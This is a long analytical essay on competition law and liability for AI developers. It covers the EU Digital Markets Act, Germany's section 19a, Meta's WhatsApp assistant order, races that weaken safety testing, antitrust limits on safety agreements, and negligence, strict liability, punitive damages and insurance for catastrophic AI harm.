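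AWS and Azure have until June 2027, six months, to comply. Some duties apply to them without difficulty. The two services must let customers switch between software services that run on their clouds, give customers continuous access to their data so that they can move it elsewhere, and not use business customers' confidential data to compete with them. But Kirkwood finds that few of the other duties suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating that question. It has therefore decided who is bound by the rules before finding out whether they fit. If they do not, it can adapt some of them, which would give it a say in both who is bound and what the rules require.

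### Germany's section 19a

Germany adopted its own law for large digital companies, section 19a of its competition act, in January 2021, before the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act. Section 19a has no numerical thresholds for designation. The Federal Cartel Office, which enforces it, first decides whether a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". It considers the company's financial strength, its access to data, its presence on connected markets and how much other businesses depend on it. The finding lasts five years. The office has made this finding about Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

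A designated company does not have to change anything unless the office forbids some of its conduct. The statute lists the types of conduct the office may forbid, such as favouring one's own products or making it hard for users to move their data. The company can keep a practice if it proves that the practice is objectively justified. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, skipping a level of the courts. The court confirmed Amazon's designation in April 2024, less than two years after the office made it.

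| | Digital Markets Act | Section 19a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How a company comes under the law | Usually by reaching published numbers | By an official assessment |
| When the duties bind | Six months after designation | When the office issues an order |
| Whether the company can justify its conduct | Only under narrow exceptions | Yes, if it proves the justification |

The German law leaves more to officials at both stages, but it is less likely to ban something useful, because officials can decide not to act against a harmless practice and companies can explain why a practice is justified. The law also needs less revision when a new kind of service appears. In October 2023 Google promised Germany's Federal Cartel Office that it would give users more control over their data in services the EU's Act did not cover, such as Gmail.

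Section 19a resembles the monopoly office that Eucken wanted, because in both cases an independent authority identifies the few firms that competition does not control and gives them orders. The EU's Act depends less on such orders, but it still uses them in its specification decisions.

### Whether the Act is ordoliberal, and how rule-like it is

In *Regulating Tech Titans*, Massarotto (2026) claims that all the Act's core features come from ordoliberalism, listing a strong state, formal rules, a focus on big firms, and the aims of fairness and contestability. She uses this history to argue that the United States should not copy the Act, because American competition law grew out of a different tradition. The business ethicist Manuel Wörsdörfer judges the Act by ordoliberal ideas and supports it, but wants it to go further. Küsters and Oakes made their ordoliberal case for more per se rules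 in 2021, while the Act was still a proposal.

The resemblance is real, but it proves less about the Act's origins than Massarotto suggests. The description of a strong state writing formal rules for big firms could also fit American railway regulation in the nineteenth century. The Act resembles Eucken's treatment of monopolists more than his general framework. His law on cartels would bind every firm, while the Act binds seven companies. The Act selects most of them by numerical thresholds, which makes it more general than a licence for a particular firm, but it was clear in advance which companies would meet those thresholds.

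ICLE also connects the Act to ordoliberalism, as a criticism. It stresses the ordoliberals' faith in a public-spirited elite and quotes Böhm's view that the state should replace competition with direct command where command was more suitable. Böhm wrote this under the Nazi regime and explicitly within the limits it had set, so the passage is weak evidence of what he would have said freely. Under his later idea of a private-law society, officials have no such power.

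ICLE's main argument is that the Act gives the Commission open-ended power because nobody can measure when a market has become fair or contestable enough. If users leave a gatekeeper, the Commission can say that the Act is working, and if they stay, it can call for stronger enforcement. The Commission also learns about compliance largely from businesses that benefit from further demands on gatekeepers. Spotify, Epic Games and others founded a coalition in 2020 that lobbied for the Act and now has more than 80 members. In ICLE's account, the gatekeepers' competitors and business customers capture the regulator.

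This argument is persuasive for some duties but not others. The Commission cannot fine a company simply for being unfair, since it must find a breach of a listed duty. It has little discretion over the timetable for WhatsApp, but a great deal over the fee that Apple may charge for finding a customer. ICLE reasonably calls the latter price regulation without a cost model or a specialist tribunal. Hoppmann would have had the same objection, because nobody knows what the fee would be under competition. But ICLE exaggerates when it says that judges mostly look only for manifest errors, since the EU courts interpret the law for themselves and can change a fine.

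ICLE wants to restrain the Commission by making it prove harm and consider efficiencies. That would make cases harder for the Commission to win, but it would also make their outcomes as hard to predict as they were for Intel. An ordoliberal such as Vanberg would prefer to restrain the Commission with a more exact rule. The law could state, for instance, that a gatekeeper may charge a developer at most a certain percentage for a certain number of months after finding it a customer.

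The Commission calls "constant regulatory dialogue" with gatekeepers and others its primary method of enforcement, which is another reason to doubt that the Act runs by rules alone. By April 2026 it had opened only seven investigations into breaches and four specification proceedings. It left most other questions about what the duties require to these talks, and it accepts that it could tell outsiders more about them. A competitor can read the Act and still not know what the Commission has accepted from Apple. The Commission could make the next case more predictable by publishing each settled interpretation as guidance for every gatekeeper. But Apple's devices and Google's search page are so different that general guidance would often have to return to broad words like "fair".

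## Competition rules applied to AI companies

A frontier developer needs chips to train its models, data centres to house the chips, and an app, search page or phone through which customers can use those models. Competition among developers achieves little if one company controls something they all need.

### Where power lies in the AI supply chain

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the squares. Ten companies with 10 per cent each score 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

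| Layer | Largest companies | Score | Where competition comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Nvidia, with 80 per cent or more of AI chips for data centres on most estimates for 2024 and 2025 | At least 6,400 | Google and Amazon design their own chips |
| Cloud | Amazon 28 per cent, Microsoft 21, Google 14 | At least 1,400 | Smaller providers, though switching is hard |
| Models | Anthropic 40 per cent, OpenAI 27, Google 21 (share of business spending, late 2025) | At least 2,700 | The leaders overtake one another |
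| Distribution | Google, with about 90 per cent of web searches | At least 8,100 | Chatbots with their own apps |

The figures for models are estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. The model layer looks more concentrated than the cloud layer in these figures, but the ranking of the leading model developers has changed quickly. In 2023 Menlo estimated OpenAI's share at 50 per cent and Anthropic's at 12 per cent. Amazon, by contrast, has led the cloud market since it began. A score for a single year is therefore weak evidence of how secure a leader is.

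Power is more secure at the two ends of the chain. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture their most advanced chips. At the other end, Apple's and Google's software runs nearly every smartphone, and in January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models for its own assistant. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people without help from either company, so an outsider can still reach users, but ChatGPT had the advantage of being first.

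Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a competitive market as one with several rivals at each layer of the supply chain and no company active in more than one layer. Google is active in all four. This standard seems too strict, because Google's chips are among the few alternatives to Nvidia's, and Google might never have developed them without its own cloud business and models. Their warning against waiting to intervene is more convincing. Competition officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed how digital markets come to favour one winner, and Stucke and Ezrachi argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

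### Partnerships and hiring deals

Merger control is the part of competition law that applies in advance. Companies above certain sizes must report a merger and wait for approval. The EU's main test covers mergers where the companies have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. It also requires a lasting change of control. A young AI company may be worth billions but have almost no turnover, and a large company can gain much of what it wants from such a firm without taking control.

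| Deal | What the larger company obtained | What the authorities decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, from 2019 | A share of profits and the role of exclusive cloud provider, for more than $13 billion | The European Commission found no lasting control in 2024. The UK authority found influence but not control in 2025 |
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Two founders, most of the staff and a licence to the models, for a reported $650 million | The UK authority treated it as a merger and cleared it. Germany's called it a merger but had no power to review it |
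| Amazon and Anthropic, 2023–2024 | A minority stake and a large cloud customer, for $8 billion | The UK authority found that Anthropic's British business was too small for a review |

Seven EU countries asked the Commission to examine the Inflection deal. They withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. Germany has a separate threshold for deals worth more than €400 million, meant for start-ups with little turnover. It applies only if the start-up does substantial business in Germany, which Inflection did not.

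None of this proves that the deals were harmful. The UK authority examined the Inflection deal and concluded that the start-up's chatbot was a weak competitor. *Weniger KI-Risiken durch mehr Wettbewerb* (Küsters and Vöpel, 2024) reports the view that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI resembled a "killer acquisition", in which a large company buys a promising start-up to prevent competition. OpenAI has since become one of Microsoft's rivals. Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft kept about 27 per cent of the company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The Inflection deal raises a different concern, because the start-up's best people now work for Microsoft and a later order cannot send them back.

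Lawmakers could close the gap with a broader rule or with more discretion. A lower threshold would catch more deals but force many harmless ones to wait. Some countries, including Italy, instead let their competition authority call in deals that fall below the thresholds, so investors cannot know in advance whether a deal will be called in. Italy used this power in 2024 when Nvidia bought the software company Run:ai, and referred the deal to the Commission, which cleared it. The Commission can also challenge a merger after it is completed under Article 102, but only if the buyer already held a dominant position.

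In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Lianos argues that authorities should act on credible evidence of a threat before anyone can prove harm. He argues that markets with strong feedback can tip suddenly and irreversibly, so an authority should risk intervening in some harmless cases rather than miss a serious one. Supporters of licensing reason the same way about dangerous models, but the argument is weaker for markets because governments can undo a monopoly, though at great expense. His most useful proposal is a set of "precautionary defaults", presumptions triggered by a defined event. For instance, a law could presume harm whenever one of the three largest cloud providers buys more than a tenth of a frontier developer, and companies could check that rule before signing a deal.

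### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke through Meta's tools for businesses (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta had changed its terms on 15 October 2025 to exclude companies whose main service was a general-purpose assistant. An airline could still use a chatbot to answer its customers, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT, while Meta's own assistant remained on WhatsApp.

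The Commission opened a case in December 2025 and sent Meta its formal objections in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. In March, Meta offered rival AI chatbots access to WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered one month of free access. Hancock reported in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that the Commission treated the fee as equivalent to the ban. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms within five working days.

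This was only the second time since 2004 that the European Commission had ordered interim measures, after the Broadcom case. The Commission issued the order about six months after opening the case, compared with more than three years for the Android decision. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta risks a fine if it disobeys, and said it would appeal. The investigation has no deadline, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

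Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that it had restored real access by letting them in for a fee. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, which MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises. Meta's first argument is stronger for some rivals than others. OpenAI has an app that people already use, while a small company like Luzia gains far more from being inside a service with billions of users.

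The price is the most difficult part of the order. Meta complained that some of the largest companies in the world would now use a paid product for free while ordinary European businesses paid for it. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, told reporters that the fee was not "economically sustainable for competitors", but Chan notes that she gave no details. The Commission restored the old terms, which avoided having to calculate a fair fee in a few months. It may still have to calculate one in its final decision, and it would then face Hoppmann's objection to prices set by officials.

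### Google's use of publishers' articles

Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its list of links. Its AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. Both draw on articles whose publishers earn money only when readers visit their sites. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an Article 102 case to find out whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers who cannot refuse them without disappearing from search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train models while its terms bar competing developers from doing the same.

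In most of the technology cases, the victim was a competitor. Here the main victims would be suppliers, which brings the case closer to the treaty's examples of abuse. Google's AI answers may also keep out competing developers, who have to pay for articles that Google gets in exchange for a place in its results.

In June 2026 Google announced that publishers could withhold their content from its AI features without losing their ranking. On the same day, Britain's competition authority ordered it to offer such a choice. According to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), the European Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, asking whether they would use the option and why. Their answers could determine whether the Commission fines Google.

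Suppose ten news sites report the same football match and one of them opts out. Google can still write its summary from the other nine. The site that opted out loses its link in the summary, and most readers satisfied with the summary still do not visit the site. Each site may therefore stay in even if all ten would be better off outside, so low use of the option would not be evidence that publishers are content with Google's terms. The ten also could not safely agree to withdraw together, because competition law may treat a joint refusal to supply as a cartel.

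Five French publishing associations joined the case on 29 October, three months after Google launched the features in France. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement contains no traffic figures. The Commission has not yet decided the case.

### AI services under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act does not list AI models or chatbots as a type of service, but it applies to AI that is part of a listed service, such as Google Search. In July 2026, a month after the WhatsApp order, the Commission used the Act to specify how Google must open Android to competing assistants. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* treats the two decisions as parts of one strategy.

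A chatbot might also qualify as a search engine or a virtual assistant, both of which are on the list. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, up from about 41 million in the six months before. The later figure is above the Act's threshold of 45 million, but a company must normally exceed it in three financial years. If 2025 counts as the first, the presumption could apply to OpenAI from early 2028. The Commission could act sooner only by investigating the company individually, as it did with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

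Adding AI as a new type of service would remove the doubt about its category, but there would still be a wait. The Commission's April 2026 review did not propose this change, but a German government commission asked for it the same month.

### What writers close to ordoliberalism want

*KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), the final report of Germany's Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, divides regulation into two kinds. The first, which includes the Digital Markets Act and competition law, makes fair and open competition possible. The second, which includes data protection law and the AI Act (the EU's general law on AI), serves other protective purposes and, according to the report, causes disproportionate work in places. The report recommends that the German government support strict enforcement of the first kind and simplify the second.

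It recommends finishing cases under the Digital Markets Act within a year, compared with the 28 months the Google cases took. It also wants closer control of minority stakes, AI partnerships and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's team instead of buying the start-up. For the AI Act, which includes safety duties for developers of the most capable models, it wants longer transition periods and a distinction between business and consumer products.

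Eucken's principles covered harm to outsiders as well as monopoly, so he would not have recognised this division. A safety duty that binds every developer belongs to the framework as much as the Digital Markets Act does. The commission's other proposals are further from his views. They include a state fund of about €300 billion to invest in future industries and a promise that public bodies will buy European AI infrastructure. Both would have the government choose among firms. The commission's members included executives of Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary and Schwarz Digits, which compete with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services and would benefit from such purchases.

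In *The E.U.'s artificial intelligence act*, Wörsdörfer judged the 2023 drafts of the AI Act by a revised version of ordoliberalism. He welcomed a binding law in place of voluntary codes of ethics, but thought the drafts put business interests ahead of human rights, defined AI systems unclearly and dealt poorly with generative AI. He proposed independent assessment where the drafts would have let companies assess themselves, and cited other scholars who wanted every system independently assessed before it reached the market.

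Wörsdörfer also repeats Eucken's objection that case-by-case decisions are unpredictable and open to lobbying. This objection is compatible with assessing AI systems individually if the assessor checks each one against a published standard and must pass any that meets it. It conflicts with letting officials decide the level of risk one system at a time, as some of the scholars Wörsdörfer cites suggest.

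Küsters and Vöpel work at the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a think tank that assesses EU policy by ordoliberal principles. They argue that competition can itself reduce the dangers of AI. A few companies now fight over a market they expect only one of them to win, so they spend more on getting ahead than on serving users. The paper's examples are from early 2023, when Microsoft added an erratic chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google rushed out a rival chatbot whose first demonstration contained an error. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

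Küsters and Vöpel argue that in a more open market, careful developers would have a reason to show customers that their models are safer, and customers could choose those models. A wider range of models would also make one flaw less likely to disrupt the whole financial system. Licences would work against both effects by keeping out competitors. Besides competition, Küsters and Vöpel supported the AI Act, outside audits, open models and clearer liability.

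The argument is weakest where it relies on customers to choose safer models. A bank will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, because it bears the cost of those mistakes. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Someone who wants such help will prefer the least careful developer, and the victims are not customers. Competition therefore rewards the kinds of safety that buyers notice, but not the kinds that would prevent most of the harm governments fear from frontier models.

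### Whether competition makes developers less careful

Many people who worry about AI think instead that competition is the source of the danger. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 10 billion. Each can test its model fully or release it early. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one releases early, it has an 80 per cent chance. An early release costs the developer 1 billion in repairs and lost reputation, and puts outsiders at risk. The table gives expected profits in billions, based on these invented numbers.

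| | B tests fully | B releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests fully | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 7 |
| A releases early | A 7, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

Company A earns 2 billion more by releasing early, whatever company B does, and the same is true of B. So even if neither company is reckless, both release early and earn 4 billion each, although they would have earned 5 billion each if both had tested.

More competitors can strengthen the incentive to release early. If four developers all test fully, each expects only 2.5 billion. If one of them could still have an 80 per cent chance of winning by releasing early, its gain from doing so would rise from 2 billion to 4.5 billion. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found a similar effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams that can trade safety for speed. In their model, adding teams can increase the danger,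 and so can letting teams know each other's progress.

The result changes if being first is worth less. Suppose customers can switch easily, so that an early release raises a developer's chance of winning only from 50 to 55 per cent. Releasing early while its competitor tests then yields 4.5 billion, less than the 5 billion from testing. Testing is also better if the competitor releases early. Competition policy can therefore add danger by bringing more companies into a race for one prize, or reduce it by preventing the winner from locking in customers.

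Küsters and Vöpel accept part of the opposing case. They expect the risk of catastrophe to be highest with a few large developers and lower with either a monopoly or many small competitors. They derive this curve by analogy with research on innovation, not from evidence about safety. The curve is also hard to base policy on. Training a frontier model is so expensive that competition policy might raise the number of developers from four to eight but hardly to a hundred, and nobody knows which side of the peak eight would be on. A monopolist could take its time, but Küsters and Vöpel warn that companies without competition grow sluggish, and outsiders could not check a monopolist's claims against another developer's tests.

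Direct evidence from AI is limited, but it suggests a race in which competition weakens safety precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, when they had previously had months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may be true, so shorter testing alone does not prove that testing got worse. The framework clause is better evidence because in it OpenAI linked its precautions to what competitors do.

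There is more data on older industries. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues, analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York. Garages that faced more local competition passed more cars, since a driver whose car fails can go elsewhere next time. As with dangerous AI models, the customer wanted leniency and the harm fell on other people. The evidence from airlines is more reassuring. Flying continued to become safer after the United States opened airlines to competition on prices and routes in 1978, but the government kept its safety rules. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, had more accidents, so there was pressure on safety even in that industry.

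The comparison supports combining competition with a minimum standard that every company must meet. In the example, a penalty that raised the cost of an early release from 1 billion to 4 billion would make full testing the better choice for both developers. But a national law does not bind foreign developers that stay out of the country's market. Küsters and Vöpel see a second race, this one between governments, in which each country with leading developers avoids strict rules because the others do. They conclude that countries can escape this race only by coordinating, which competition law does not help them do.

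### Whether competitors may agree on safety

Developers could escape the race by agreeing to test fully, but competition law is strictest about agreements between competitors. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pact between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pause training for six months would closely fit this description.

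The ban exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, on much the same conditions as the efficiency defence under Article 102. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. The Commission can give informal guidance on novel questions, but the guidance does not bind the courts.

Much useful cooperation carries little risk under competition rules. Developers can tell one another about new ways to trick models into giving dangerous answers, or publish common test methods that anyone may use. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. The risk grows if companies also discuss prices or release dates, and is greatest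 if they agree to hold products back.

American courts have been reluctant to accept safety as a reason for limiting competition. In 1978 an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price told the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that the law does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement on AI tests would be easier to defend than a ban on price competition, because courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards, but the defense of a joint pause would be close to the engineers' argument.

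A cartel among European car makers gave grounds for this distrust. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met for years to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. They agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. AI developers who agree on a minimum amount of testing might likewise end up doing no more than that.

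A statute avoids most of these problems. If parliament requires every developer to run certain tests before release, the developers don't need an agreement, and a company can still test more and advertise that it does. Companies are also not liable under Article 101 for conduct that the law compels. But lawmakers would probably take the content of the tests from the developers, and Böhm's trade associations showed how readily an industry writes terms that suit its members.

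## Liability for harm caused by AI models

Under liability rules, a developer pays for the damage its models do, in line with Eucken's liability principle, and decides for itself how to prevent that damage. Lawmakers don't need to write a list of safety tests.

### How damages guide a developer

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might do $100 million of damage to other people. Testing makes this less likely, but each round finds fewer faults than the last. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

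| Spending on tests | Probability of harm | Expected damages | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5% | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2% | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 1% | 1 | 7 |

If the developer has to pay for any damage, it spends $3 million on testing. Raising the budget from $1 million to $3 million costs $2 million and saves $3 million in expected damages, whereas raising it to $6 million costs another $3 million and saves only $1 million. The $3 million budget is also best for society because it minimizes the total cost of testing and harm, and the developer chooses it without an official having to calculate it.

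Steven Shavell (2005) sets out the general argument in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm it does. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, and so does an injurer that has to pay h. Both reach the minimum where −p′(x)h = 1, the point at which the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. A developer that expects to pay less than h will take less care than this.

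### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

The example assumed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If a court sets reasonable care at $3 million of tests, the developer still spends $3 million, because it then owes nothing for any harm. Spending only $1 million would bring its expected cost to $6 million. But to set that standard, the court has to know what tests cost and how well they work, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

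Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court found the owner negligent because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost. AI developers therefore can't lower the legal standard by all testing too little.

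Negligence and strict liability differ more when a developer decides whether to release a model at all. Suppose the model is worth $4 million before the cost of tests. Under negligence, the developer spends $3 million on tests and releases the model for a $1 million profit, although victims bear an expected $2 million in harm and society loses $1 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the victims' harm. It would expect to lose $1 million, so it would not release the model. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil similarly argues that current American law requires a victim to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and that not building the model does not count as one.

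In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan disputes this. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan expects a jury to treat a dangerous model the same way. He also points out that strict liability can block useful releases. If the model in the example gives strangers $3 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for, perhaps by finding flaws in free software, society gains $2 million from the release. But under strict liability the developer still expects to lose $1 million, because it pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit.

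This argument is strong for ordinary chatbots and weaker for a model that can design a pathogen, where the remaining harm may be far larger than any benefit to strangers. Weil wants courts to treat AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties as abnormally dangerous, as they treat blasting with explosives. Ramakrishnan answers that nobody can draw the line clearly. A model that attacks power stations by itself would count as abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear whether a model that finds errors in complicated code would.

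Product liability is a separate set of rules for companies that make or sell defective products. In the United States it is strict for a single badly made item, such as a bottle that explodes. When every copy has the same flaw, as with an AI model, many courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to negligence. Others ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. Product liability usually depends on a sale, so it would not cover a model that escapes during internal tests or is stolen, while negligence could cover both.

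Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can make customers pay for insurance twice, a cost its supporters tend to overlook. Many victims already have health insurance, and if developers must also insure against the same injuries, they pass the premiums on to customers.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when society should control risk through liability and when through regulation. He named four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

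Developers understand their models better than any official does, which seems to favour liability. But nobody yet understands some of the worst risks, and liability gives developers a reason not to investigate them. A developer that tests for a danger, finds it and releases the model anyway has produced evidence for anyone who later sues. Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful in AI, where society depends on developers to discover the risks. He proposes extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or to hire independent evaluators. That would help, but he doubts it would be enough. In 2024 he called tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injuries, the best way to regulate AI. He now wants independent examiners with legal powers as well, because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

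The chance of a lawsuit varies greatly between harms. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, the conversation survives as evidence. If a terrorist uses three models and a textbook to make a weapon, his victims may be unable to prove that any one model made the difference. A developer has no record of what someone did with an openly released model on a private computer. Victims also need expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan notes that many of those qualified to testify used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, American software companies still disclaim liability in their terms of service, as makers of physical goods once did. These terms are an obstacle for customers who want to sue, but they do not bind people who never agreed to them.

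Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check everyone. The saving is large when the law governs millions of drivers but small when it governs a handful of frontier developers, since examining each new model would cost little compared with training it.

On these three considerations, liability suits a harm such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, where the victim knows whom to sue, much better than it suits an epidemic. The fourth, whether the developer can pay, makes the difference even larger. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that governments should generally use both liability and regulation, because regulators know too little about risks and injurers often escape paying in full. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the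 Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1,000 billion. The developer has assets of $50 billion. A precaution costing $200 million would halve the risk.

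| | Society | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $25 million |
| Saving | $500 million | $25 million |
| Saving minus the cost of the precaution | $300 million | −$175 million |

The precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $25 million, so the developer does not take it. The developer would need assets of at least $400 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Some companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, are worth more than that, but a disaster might wipe out much of their market value. Bankruptcy also makes a developer indifferent to how bad a disaster gets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two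 ways, each with a 1 per cent risk of disaster. If one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, strict liability gives the company no reason to prefer the release that risks the smaller disaster.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. His example is a developer that has $5 billion and might cause $200 billion of harm. Under negligence, the precaution would save this developer the whole $50 million, and it would need assets of $200 billion instead of $400 billion. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the last two columns are calculated from his figures.

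| Safety programme | Cost | Probability of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, which costs it 60 in total. Under negligence, if a court considers the advanced programme reasonable, the developer adopts it, because paying 50 and owing nothing is cheaper. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but if the court requires it, the developer goes back to the basic programme and risks liability, since 60 is much less than 200. The court would therefore get more safety by requiring only the advanced programme. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but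 by his own figures the incentive is too small, because the developer can expect to lose at most 100 and the programme would cost it 200.

Liability can increase the risk of further harm after an accident. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect $1 trillion from an AI developer after a disaster. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging developers for such disasters in advance. After smaller accidents, where the sums are small enough to collect, courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

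In the example, the developer bears only $50 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, $950 million less than the full amount. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident that costs its victims $20 million. If a court adds $9.5 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $950 million. A $200 million precaution that halves both risks now saves the developer about $500 million, so the developer takes it.

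This depends on near misses being fairly common. If their probability were 1 per cent, the right sum would be $95 billion, which the developer does not have. Weil concedes that his proposal would not work well where developers expect few warning accidents. Another danger is that a developer may prevent only the small accidents, for example with a cheap filter that leaves the disaster as likely as before. Weil would scale the punitive damages to how much preventing the accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

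This correction is sensible, but it makes the court's task even harder. The $9.5 billion figure already depends on an estimated 0.1 per cent probability of disaster. If the true probability is 0.01 per cent, the damages should be about a tenth as large, and AI experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Under strict liability, a court normally needs to measure only harm that has happened. Weil's proposal gives up this advantage but keeps the other, which is that the developer decides which precautions to take.

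American courts would also have to change their practice. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that has not occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and the multiple in the example is 475. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation, but a statute would be subject to the same constitutional limit.

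Shavell discusses a tax equal to expected harm as another answer to the problem of limited assets. The developer would pay $1 billion to release the model without the precaution and $500 million with it. It can afford either amount, and the tax doesn't depend on near misses, but officials would have to estimate the same tiny probability.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that covered the whole $1,000 billion would charge at least $1 billion, or $500 million if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would take it. But no insurer could pay such a claim. If the law instead required cover of $200 billion, the insurer and the developer together could lose at most $250 billion. The precaution would save them $125 million on average but cost $200 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. Nuclear power raises the same difficulty. According to Kierans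 and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American operators' liability to the insurance available, however much damage an accident does.

Insurance can help with smaller disasters, though it also gives the insured company less to lose. Shavell finds that compulsory cover improves care when insurers can observe precautions and adjust premiums accordingly. When they can't, compulsory cover may make companies more careless.

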